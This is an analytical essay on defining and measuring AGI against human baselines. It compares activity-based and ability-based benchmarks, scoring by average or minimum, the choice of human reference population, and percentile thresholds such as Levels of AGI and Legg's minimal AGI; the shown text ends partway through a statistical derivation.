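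GDPval excludes jobs like Nilsson's dishwasher and roofer's helper, as well as work that depends on talking to colleagues, proprietary software or much unwritten knowledge. Its prompts give the model all the context it needs, whereas office workers often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse.

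Winning comparisons is also not the same as saving labour. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, and checking a model's attempt took an expert 109 minutes. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. Suppose a professional tries GPT-5 first, checks the result and does the work herself in the other 61% of cases. Ignoring the few minutes the model takes, her average time is

$$109+0.61\times404\approx355\text{ minutes},$$

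which is only about an eighth less than doing everything herself.

Steve Newman, in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, complained that people predicted machines that could do everything humans do, though nobody in AI had "bothered to characterize what people actually do". GDPval has since done this for 44 occupations. Newman started with paid jobs, reasoning that most of the effects people expect from AI involve paid work. But he also included planning a child's summer, which appears in no job database. Parents do this every year, fitting together camps, friends' schedules and family holidays.

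Time-use surveys would capture what people do. The American Time Use Survey, for instance, asks people to go through everything they did the day before. A benchmark based on these diaries would cover cooking, driving and childcare, but it would nearly always miss things that people do rarely. If someone spends one hour giving first aid in ten years, out of about 58,000 waking hours, first aid would have less than a 2% chance of appearing in a list of 1,000 tasks sampled in proportion to time.

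An activity list also depends on the tools of its day. David Autor, in *Why are There still So Many Jobs*, notes that agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and that cars eliminated much of the work involving horses. An employment test weighted by the number of workers would have included a large share of farming in 1900 and very little in 2000, though people's mental abilities had presumably changed far less. MIRI quotes Nilsson's remark that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. He therefore proposed testing whether machines *could* automate the jobs, whether or not anyone had done so. This protects a list from later changes in employment, but someone still has to choose which year's jobs to include.

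Automation can lower a machine's score. If a machine can do 40 of the 100 jobs on a list, it scores 40%. Once employers have given it those 40 jobs, a new survey of what people do will include only the other 60, and the same machine will score zero.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng proposes replacing a fixed list of tasks with several days of work that a judge designs and that neither the machine nor a skilled human competitor has seen in advance. Both competitors might train as call-centre operators, then take calls and receive feedback. This makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test, and it covers learning on the job, which GDPval doesn't. However, the result depends on which tasks the judge chooses, so machines tested by different judges would be hard to compare.

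### Ten abilities from the psychologists' list

Researchers distinguish task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation, the terms used in the subtitle of *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed ability-oriented definition, which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult."

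They take their abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving many different tests to many people. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, but less reliably on a test of reaction time. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, groups tests whose scores rise and fall together, and psychologists interpret each group as an ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones, such as spatial scanning, below those.

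Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and give each of them 10% of the total, in order to reward breadth. They specify the kinds of task to set rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can replace questions that a model may have memorized. They tested two models:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
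| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and retaining them | 0% | 0% |
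| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, creating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition lists scores only for these two models. GPT-5 is several generations old, so the totals are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

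The definition deliberately excludes the combined knowledge of all experts. One well-educated adult may know tax law and another how to treat a fracture, but hardly anyone knows both, and a machine doesn't need both to match one such adult. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as human-level AI as opposed to "economy-level AI". Excluding combined expertise avoids a problem with Nilsson's test, which every human would fail. It also means a machine could score 100% and still need training before it could do most skilled jobs.

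### Where an ability list goes wrong

Ability lists depend on the tradition they come from. Hernández-Orallo uses 14 abilities in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, and Google DeepMind has proposed its own list of ten faculties. When every ability has equal weight, the way a list separates or combines abilities can change the total score. Earlier versions of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have had nine scores instead of ten, and its total would have been 61%. If they had instead merged knowledge, literacy and mathematics, on the grounds that people learn all three at school, the total would have been 47%.

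Tests made for people can also miss abilities that every adult has. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, points out in a chapter for the OECD that psychologists developed these tests to tell people apart. If every adult gets full marks on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on any other test, and factor analysis can't detect the ability behind them. An example would be recognising that the person who left the room is the same one who came back. A machine might lack such an ability without losing a point. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by including common-sense questions, such as what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, but they have to think of these questions themselves.

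The total scores also don't predict performance at work well, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not meant to. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, yet it beat professionals on more than a third of GDPval's tasks, probably because the prompts contained everything it had to remember. The missing memory would matter much more in a job that lasts for months.

Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020) try to connect the two kinds of list in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*. They link 59 work tasks, taken from worker surveys and other databases, to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. A benchmark author could use these links to give more weight to the abilities that work requires most. But a job usually requires several abilities at once, and a machine that has each one may not be able to combine them.

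### A driver who has forgotten her algebra

A woman who drives every day may not have done any algebra since school. An activity list of 100 tasks, sampled in proportion to how people like her spend their waking hours, might include 15 driving tasks and no algebra. An ability list has 100 points, divided equally among the ten abilities above. If the five branches of mathematics count equally, algebra is worth 2 points. Driving earns no points because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, though she gets some credit for her reaction time and for noticing things quickly.

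The machine in this example can do algebra but can't drive. All the scores are made up.

| | Activity list: the woman | Activity list: the machine | Ability list: the woman | Ability list: the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Algebra | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Everything else | 75 of 85 | 80 of 85 | 78 of 98 | 78 of 98 |
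| **Total** | **90** | **80** | **78** | **80** |

She scores ten points higher than the machine on the activity list and two points lower on the ability list. Both results are correct. The activity list is better for judging whether the machine could take over her day, but it doesn't show that she has forgotten how to solve an equation. The ability list does show this, but a neighbour who had never learned to drive would get the same total on it.

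The ability list includes only her present skills, so she gets no credit for algebra that she might relearn in a weekend with a textbook. Giving her that credit would require measuring latent capability.

### Averages hide what is missing

Adding up ten equally weighted scores amounts to averaging them. If $a_i$ is the score on ability $i$, out of 10, the average is

$$A=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}a_i,$$

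and an alternative is to take the lowest score, $M=\min(a_1,\ldots,a_{10})$. Here are both for GPT-5 and two imaginary machines, with the abilities in the same order as before:

| Machine | Scores out of 10 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6, 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Excellent, but stores no new memories | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Good at everything | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 |

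The two imaginary machines have the same average, though one of them can't form new memories and would have to relearn its job every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reserving "AGI" for a score of 100%. No ability can score above 100%, so the average reaches 100% only if every ability does, and it then equals the minimum. But if the pass mark were lowered to 90%, the machine that can't form new memories would qualify.

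In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, which left him unable to form lasting memories of new events. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. A high average score would have hidden his memory loss, the most important fact about his condition.

Using the lowest score can be just as misleading in the other direction. A profoundly deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, but it would be absurd to conclude that she lacks general intelligence. She can read what other people hear, whereas Molaison had no comparable substitute for forming new memories. So it seems sensible to require a minimum score for abilities that nothing else can replace and to average the rest, though people will disagree about which abilities are irreplaceable.

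A minimum is also more sensitive to measurement error than an average. Suppose a machine's true score is 90 out of 100 on all ten abilities, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of the ten results will usually be within about 3 points of 90, but the lowest result will be about 82 on average. If the required minimum is 85, this machine will usually fail, so the benchmark's author needs longer tests or a lower minimum.

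A model can also score well on a list of activities while failing at one of them. GDPval has equal numbers of tasks for each of 44 occupations, so losing every comparison in one occupation lowers a model's total by only 2.3 percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues also publish results for each occupation, which are more useful than the total to an employer in one where the model is weak.

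## Choose which people count

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 AI systems with 55 people on the same kind of task. Each had to use three years of a company's accounts to build a spreadsheet forecasting the company's finances and estimating what its shares are worth. On a scale of 0 to 100, finance students averaged 43.2, junior analysts 66.0 and senior analysts 88.3. The best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4.

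Claude's result is above human level if the humans are finance students and below it if they are analysts. Claude beat 3 of the 18 junior analysts and none of the 12 senior ones. Most adults have never built a financial model and would presumably score close to zero, so almost any working spreadsheet would score above them.

The choice of population matters even within one profession. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this figure fits a chart of scores from a February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The same score would put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of first-time candidates, and the 48th of first-time candidates who passed.

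These figures differ because a machine's percentile in a mixed population is a weighted average of its percentiles in the groups that make it up:

$$F=\sum_g w_g F_g$$

Here $F$ is the share of the whole population that scores below the machine, $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, and $F_g$ is the share of that group that scores below the machine. Everyone who failed the bar exam scored below GPT-4, so $F_g$ is 1 for them. If 27% of first-timers fail and $F_g$ is 0.48 for those who pass, then $F=0.73\times0.48+0.27\times1\approx0.62$, which agrees with Martínez's estimate. Adding weaker candidates to the population raises the machine's percentile.

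### Seven reference populations

In an earlier example, a machine completed 130 of 200 office tasks, which put it at the 72nd percentile of all adults but only the 20th percentile of people who do such work for a living. The table extends the example to other populations, again with made-up figures.

| Reference population | Share the machine beats | What the comparison is good for | Main weakness |
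|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 85% | Claims about humanity | Includes babies, and nobody can test a fair sample |
| Adults with secondary schooling | 66% | Claims about general adult competence | Leaves out many old people and people in poor countries |
| Crowd workers | 60% | Checking quickly that people can do the tasks | Uneven effort |
| University students | 50% | The same | Young and used to exams |
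| Well-educated adults | 45% | Claims about what a broad education provides | Somebody has to define "well-educated" |
| People who already have the skill | 30% | Judging whether the machine does the task well | Different people for each task |
| Professionals | 20% | Claims about jobs | Expensive, and professionals disagree |

Crowd workers are people who do short paid tasks online. Researchers like using them because hundreds can take a test within days. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 crowd workers solved puzzles in small simulated worlds, and their results varied a great deal, often because some tried harder than others. A baseline from crowd workers may therefore measure behaviour even though the benchmark's author wanted to measure capability.

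Crowd workers also differ from the general population, but researchers can partly correct for this with the formula above. Suppose 70 of 100 crowd workers have a degree, compared with 30% of adults, and the machine beats 40% of the graduates and 70% of the others. In the raw sample it beats $0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.7=49\%$. With the weights of the adult population it beats $0.3\times0.4+0.7\times0.7=61\%$, so the correction moves it from just below the median person to well above. The correction assumes that graduates who do crowd work resemble other graduates. It also can't account for groups with no participants, because they have no results to weight.

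Students are convenient too, and for some tasks using them may hardly change the result. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested engineers, PhD students and high-school students on questions about other people's beliefs, social customs, planning and the limits of one's own knowledge. The engineers averaged 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The highest and lowest averages were 4 points apart, compared with 45 points between Lu and colleagues' students and senior analysts. The choice of population seems to matter most for skills that take long training.

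Requiring some schooling is a compromise. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose adults with at least upper secondary education, because real-world tasks often use abilities that people develop at school. The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is a higher but vaguer standard. Some researchers adopt a standard like this without stating it in the label. The scores labeled "Human" in *BabyVision* (2026), a test of basic visual skills, come from 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

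A benchmark could instead compare machines only with people who already have the skill being tested. A machine then wouldn't get credit for translating Finnish better than people who don't speak it. But, as with Nilsson's employment test, no single person has all the skills, so the baseline for the whole benchmark is a composite of different people. It also doesn't show how many people have each skill.

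Professionals are the natural comparison for claims about work, but a benchmark needs more than one because they can disagree. Lu and colleagues took financial models that different analysts had built for the same company and graded one against another as if it were the answer key. The median score was 0.33 out of 1, and the analysts' estimates of the share price typically differed by 25%. They therefore apply an exact test to facts, such as whether the balance sheet balances, but score several matters of judgement, such as the discount rate, against the range of values that analysts use in practice.

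The reference can also be the combined answers of a group. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant several people, one particular person or nobody in particular. The better half averaged 78.5%, but the majority vote was right 86.2% of the time, since people's mistakes partly cancel out. A machine that scored 82% would therefore beat the average of the better half but score below the majority vote. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, and only one person did better. For harder problems, the group can be made up of specialists. In *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, five teams ranging from olympiad medallists to published researchers together solved 50.6% of a set of 79 problems, and only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved more. Matching the teams' combined result is much harder than matching any single mathematician.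 Neither study shows how a model compares with an ordinary adult.

### What published baselines report

Many researchers seem to take whoever is available. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 review, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, by Kevin Wei (also a co-author of the 2026 paper) and others. The review found pervasive faults: samples were small or consisted of people who were easy to recruit, people and models answered different sets of questions, and researchers did not indicate how uncertain the human score was.

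Reporting uncertainty is especially important when the human sample is small. The best model in AwarenessBench scored 66.8, which is 0.1 points above the average of just 12 engineers, and Li and colleagues conclude that it surpasses human averages. If the engineers' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented but plausible figure), the average for all such engineers could be anywhere from about 62 to 71. A difference of 0.1 therefore doesn't show whether the model is slightly better or slightly worse than engineers.

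Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, separately audited 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images and found no human baseline in 52 of them. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested, and the remaining 21 gave both. Kang and colleagues note that this is a gap in documentation and that the studies themselves may have been careful. But a reader who doesn't know who took the test can't tell which population a model has matched.

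*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Other benchmarks have little reason to leave out these details, which take a sentence or two. It would also help to report who was not allowed to take part.

### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues choose everyone alive as their reference population so that nobody can call it too narrow. They start from tests that many people have already taken and use language models to estimate how the rest of the world would do, because nobody can give a test to a fair sample of eight billion people.

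The researchers begin with questions whose human success rates are known. The questions come from school assessments (PISA and TIMSS), a free set of reasoning tests called ICAR, a two-minute reasoning test that 168,415 British adults took for the UK Biobank health study, and a set of 401 questions written to test the reliability of language models. One PISA question gives a formula that relates the length of a man's pace to the number of steps he takes per minute, and asks how fast Bernard walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. The answer is 89.6 metres per minute, or about 5.4 kilometres per hour. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds got it right.

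A language model then rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on how much it requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, using written descriptions of the levels. The ratings are criterion-referenced because they depend on the question and not on who took the test.

Next, Romero and colleagues give a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the people who took the test. They ask what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar conditions. The model has to allow for people who are much older or younger than the test takers, had less schooling, or have forgotten what they learned. The estimated share of people who succeed, $p$, then becomes a level of difficulty:

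$$L=-\log_B(p)$$

The base $B$ determines how quickly success becomes rarer. With a base of 10, a tenth of people can solve a question at level 1, a hundredth at level 2 and a thousandth at level 3. Suppose 2% of people can solve a question. Its level is then

$$L=-\log_{10}(0.02)\approx1.7.$$

Romero and colleagues found that a base of 10 doesn't suit every ability. For each ability they selected the questions on which it was the main demand, worked out the average estimated difficulty at each written level, and drew a straight line through the averages. If the slope of the line is $m$, the base is $10^m$. The slope for knowledge is 0.71, so its base is about 5.1. "Volume", which reflects how long a competent person needs for the task, has a slope of 1.50 and a base of about 32. The question that 2% of people solve has these levels:

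| Scale | Base | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 1.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Volume | 32 | 1.1 |

About 1 person in 26 reaches level 2 in knowledge ($5.1^2\approx26$), compared with about 1 in 1,000 for volume ($32^2=1{,}024$). Without the new bases, readers could miss this difference and mistakenly think that a machine at level 2 on both scales is equally good at both.

The method works less well for some other abilities. Spatial reasoning has a base of only 1.26, which would put the same question at level 17, on a scale whose written levels stop at 5. This is partly because the fitted lines don't start at zero, which the formula ignores. For social reasoning the line slopes downwards, which would mean that questions get easier at higher levels. Romero and colleagues suspect that they had too few hard examples.

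#### How good the estimates are

The estimates of $p$ are the weakest part of the method. Romero and colleagues checked them by giving five models the results of one group of test takers, such as the older ones or those from one country, and asking for the results of everyone who took the test. The models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average on ICAR, and by 12 to 16 on TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in dozens of countries.

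Assuming, without any adjustment, that everybody did as well as the group would give an error of about 0.07 on ICAR and 0.13 on TIMSS. The models clearly helped on ICAR, but on TIMSS most of them did no better than the unadjusted figures or did worse. Their estimates also matched the difficulty of the TIMSS questions less closely, with a correlation of at most 0.71 with the true success rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted figures.

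The TIMSS errors also follow a pattern. In a cluster of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between the estimates and how hard people found the questions was about 0.59. In another that includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, or almost none. Romero and colleagues see this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data increases. They may be right, but most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

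Because the scale is logarithmic, small errors in the estimated share change the level a lot when an ability is rare. With a base of 10, if the true share is 2% and the model's estimate is 5%, the level falls from 1.7 to 1.3. With an error typical of TIMSS, the estimate might be 14%, and the level would be below 1.

Nobody can check the final step, from the test takers to the world's population, because nobody has tested the world's population. The models' estimates also vary widely. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the test takers' actual results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. Some difference is expected, because the test takers were mostly young and many were students, but the two models' estimates must also differ from each other by about 17 points or more on average. Opinion research gives further reason for doubt. *Population Fidelity* (2026)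 reports that language models predicted the survey answers of population subgroups better than a simple baseline, built from the centre of the survey's results, in only 157 of 4,440 cases. Predicting opinions differs from predicting test results, but both rely on the same kind of knowledge about people.

Romero and colleagues use language models to build a scale for judging language models. They answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that one can define a unit of length from the average human foot and then use it to measure feet. This is a fair defense when comparing machines with one another, since any fixed unit will do. It doesn't support a claim such as "only 1 person in 100 can do this", which depends on the estimate being right. For now the scale looks useful for making different tests roughly comparable, but too uncertain to support exact claims about humanity. Testing a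 few hundred people from groups missing from the existing data would probably improve it more than better prompts would.

### Whether people vary too much to be a standard

Some researchers think no population can provide the right benchmark. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities into one level. He adds that even a representative human wouldn't help because people aren't general, as LeCun also argued. He concludes that "human-level" is merely "a sociological comparison".

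Aguilera Briones (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, grading definitions of AGI partly on how precisely they specify what the machine must match. Definitions that require a system to match or exceed human performance across tasks get the lowest grade because they don't specify which humans, so whoever claims to have met them can choose a favourable group afterwards. OpenAI's charter gets a middling grade because it implies a comparison with workers. Aguilera Briones did all the grading himself, but readers can easily confirm it by reading the definitions.

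Both complaints have the same remedy, which is to state the distribution. Let $H$ be a named population, $s$ the machine's score on named tasks under named conditions, and $F_H(s)$ the share of $H$ that scores below $s$. Then

$$F_H(s)\ge q$$

is a definite claim for any chosen $q$, and testers can check it by sampling people from $H$. Variation among people is no obstacle, because without it everyone would have the same score and a percentile would mean nothing. Majumdar himself thinks that claims about AGI make sense once somebody specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. A population is one more thing to specify. The result is still a sociological comparison, as he says, but so is the statement that a child is tall for her age, and doctors find that useful. His point that people aren't general counts against using people to define generality.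 It doesn't count against measuring whether a machine can do what they do.

A harder version of the objection is that people differ in what they are good at, as well as in how good they are. Suppose a benchmark covers ten abilities and a machine is exactly at the median on each. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the number would be higher, but still far less than half. A machine that is average at everything therefore has an unusual profile for a person. Publishing the distribution for each ability makes this visible, but doesn't settle which profile to treat as the human one.

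Stating which population was chosen also doesn't justify the choice. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that any definition of intelligence partly reflects its authors' values, and that definitions of AGI often present such choices as technical ones. The choice of population is one example. An author has good reason to pick professionals if they are interested in employment, and good reason to avoid them if they are interested in whether a machine understands ordinary life. Authors who explain why they chose a population give readers a chance to disagree with their reasons.

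### Who is left out

Almost every baseline excludes some people. UK Biobank recruited only people aged 40 to 69, and PISA tests only 15-year-olds who are at school. *RAIL* (2026), a test of what AI models can do with sound, has a baseline of 24 adults with normal hearing, and the study with 517 crowd workers screened out colour-blind people. Selecting people by one characteristic often changes the sample's makeup in other ways. In countries where schooling has expanded, older people are less likely to have finished secondary school, so requiring it excludes a larger share of them than of younger people.

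Excluding people can raise or lower the benchmark. Suppose a machine beats 40% of people aged 15 and over and everyone younger, and a quarter of the population is under 15. It beats $0.75\times0.4+0.25\times1=55\%$ of everyone, so including children moves it from below the median to above it. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that a world population that includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline may be easier for AI to match than a sample of healthy, educated people. Excluding a small group has much less effect. If a machine beats half of a sample that leaves out 5% of adults, adding them could raise its percentile to 52.5 at most.

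There can be good reasons to leave people out. In the earlier example, the deaf mathematician's zero for auditory processing doesn't show how well she reasons. A market trader who can't read would get no marks on a written test of percentages, even if he works out discounts correctly all day. Such scores would be misleading, and it would be better to offer the task in another form, such as a transcript or a spoken question. If the task is listening itself, no other form will do, and the accurate description of the baseline is "adults with normal hearing", not "humans".

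Children can be a useful reference population of their own. BabyVision also tested groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. A model that does worse than three-year-olds at a visual task is missing something that people acquire early, which a comparison with graduates alone wouldn't reveal.

If a baseline leaves out a group, the result doesn't apply to that group, but this doesn't imply that its members are less intelligent, any more than a baseline of accountants implies it about surgeons. Authors have reason to say so explicitly when they exclude disabled people or people without schooling, because others have drawn that conclusion about them before. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall the long-standing criticism that intelligence tests are racist and ableist. For example, teachers' low expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype can lower some people's scores, and standardized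 tests don't account for what disabled people can do with the support they have in ordinary life.

Including people doesn't determine their worth either. Some people would score below a language model on every question in a benchmark, and babies certainly would. Pocket calculators have been better than nearly everyone at arithmetic for decades, and that hasn't made anyone's life matter less. Romero and colleagues say their scales measure the probability of success at particular tasks, not "sentience, agency, or general human worth".

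## Choose the point in the human range that a system must reach

After naming a population, a benchmark's author must choose $q$ in the formula $F_H(s)\ge q$, which is the share of those people whom the machine must outscore. At $q=0.5$ it has to beat the median person, and at $q=0.99$ it has to beat almost everyone.

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, each scored out of 100. With made-up figures, the bars might look like this:

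| | Retelling a story | Reading X-rays | Proving new theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Median person with the skill | 70 | 80 | 30 |
| Best person on each task | 97 | 96 | 75 |
| Everyone working together | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| **The machine** | **75** | **85** | **20** |

The machine beats the median adult on all three tasks, which shows that it has no gaps that would be surprising in an ordinary person. But the median adult is a very low bar for any task that takes training. Scores of 11 on X-rays and 1 on theorems would have been enough, so the result shows almost nothing about the machine's ability at either.

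The median person with the skill is a more natural bar for claims about work. A hospital that is content with typical radiologists has reason to consider a machine that reads X-rays as well as they do, though radiologists also do other work. Reading X-rays this well would not qualify the machine in other skills, such as proving theorems.

If a machine beat the best person on each task, nobody could improve on its work by giving the task to a human instead. It might still fall short of what people achieve together. No single engineer could design a modern airliner, so a machine that can do it alone has matched a whole company, not just its best employee. Matching an organisation is also the hardest standard to test, since the organisation may need years to complete the task.

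### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, turn several of these bars into a scale. They rate narrow systems as well as general ones, and their narrow examples give a sense of the levels:

| Level | Bar | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
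| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

"Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's English writing only with writing by adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system gets a rating if it reaches the required level on most cognitive tasks. They decline to specify how many tasks count as "most", but they expect a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, since people are also inconsistent across tasks and we still call them generally intelligent. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as emerging AGI, because these systems were competent at short essays and simple programming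 but not at most other tasks.

No human would count as competent on this scale. An accountant who drives well and speaks two languages has no skill at most other things that skilled adults do, such as reading X-rays or translating Finnish, so she would probably rate as emerging. This is acceptable in a scale for machines, but it makes "competent AGI" a much higher standard than the name suggests. Romero and colleagues use everyone alive as the reference population, which puts the median surgeon above 99.9% of people at surgery. Morris and colleagues say that their competent level fits Legg's definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things that people can typically do. That seems right for retelling a story, which nearly everyone can do, but not for surgery.

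A machine at the top level, "outperforms 100% of humans", has usually outperformed only the people who took the test, and the best score among them depends on how many there were. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 people will score about 138 on average, the best of 10,000 about 158, and the best of a million about 173. The median stays near 100 in every case. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a machine to match the best person in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

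### Minimal AGI, full AGI and Einstein

Legg co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, but in interviews he concentrates on two points in the human range. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he calls an agent "minimal AGI" if it can do at least what people typically can. He says that a machine below this bar would still fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher bar would require things that many people can't do. "Full AGI" covers everything that human cognition can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He separates the two because people who can build a machine with typical human abilities may not know how to build one with extraordinary abilities.

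Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The machine first attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and it fails the test if it fails any of them. If it passes them all, a team of people, who may inspect its inner workings, spends a month or two looking for another cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine can't. If they find none, Legg would accept that the machine is a minimal AGI for most practical purposes. This test requires a lower level of performance on each task than *Levels of AGI* does, but the machine must pass every task.

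In that interview, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and thought full AGI would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

Hassabis also expects AGI soon, within two to three years of October 2026, but he means something closer to Legg's full AGI: a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He and Legg therefore disagree more than their dates suggest. Legg told the podcast that he often finds the reverse. Someone whose forecast differs from his by a decade or more may expect the same events but use "AGI" differently.

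Hassabis has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test. Developers train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes this version, as does Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, which reports his speech at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a different version, in which the system's knowledge stops at 1901 and it has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including the one on special relativity.

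The cutoff matters a good deal. Einstein realised in 1907 that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and by 1911 he had used this to predict that gravity bends light. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would already have the central idea of general relativity, but it would still have to find the mathematics, which took Einstein four more years and the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician.

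A pass would be impressive evidence that a machine can do physics as well as anyone ever has, but poor evidence of breadth, since the same machine might be unable to plan a child's summer. A failure would be harder to interpret. If AGI means the full range of human abilities, a system that can't do what Einstein did isn't AGI. But language models learn from enormous amounts of text, most of it written long after 1911, so a system trained only on earlier text might fail because it had too little to learn from. Nearly everyone alive in 1911, including most physicists, would also have failed.

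### Above the median on all ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, they would work out what percentage of a sample of adults the machine outperforms, giving a profile of ten percentiles rather than a single number.

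They then interpret some profiles. A machine that scores above the median on all ten faculties, they say, would "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". Whether this is true depends on how one reads the claim.

If the ten faculties were unrelated, only $(1/2)^{10}$ of people, or about 0.1%, would be above the median on all of them. The real share is higher, as the previous section noted, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. One way to get this is to give each person a general component $G$, which affects all her faculties, and ten specific components $E_1,\ldots,E_{10}$, one for each faculty. All eleven are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Her score on faculty $i$ is

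$$X_i=\frac{G+E_i}{\sqrt2}.$$

Each score then has variance 1 and median 0. Two different scores share only $G$, so their correlation is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{2}=\frac12.$$

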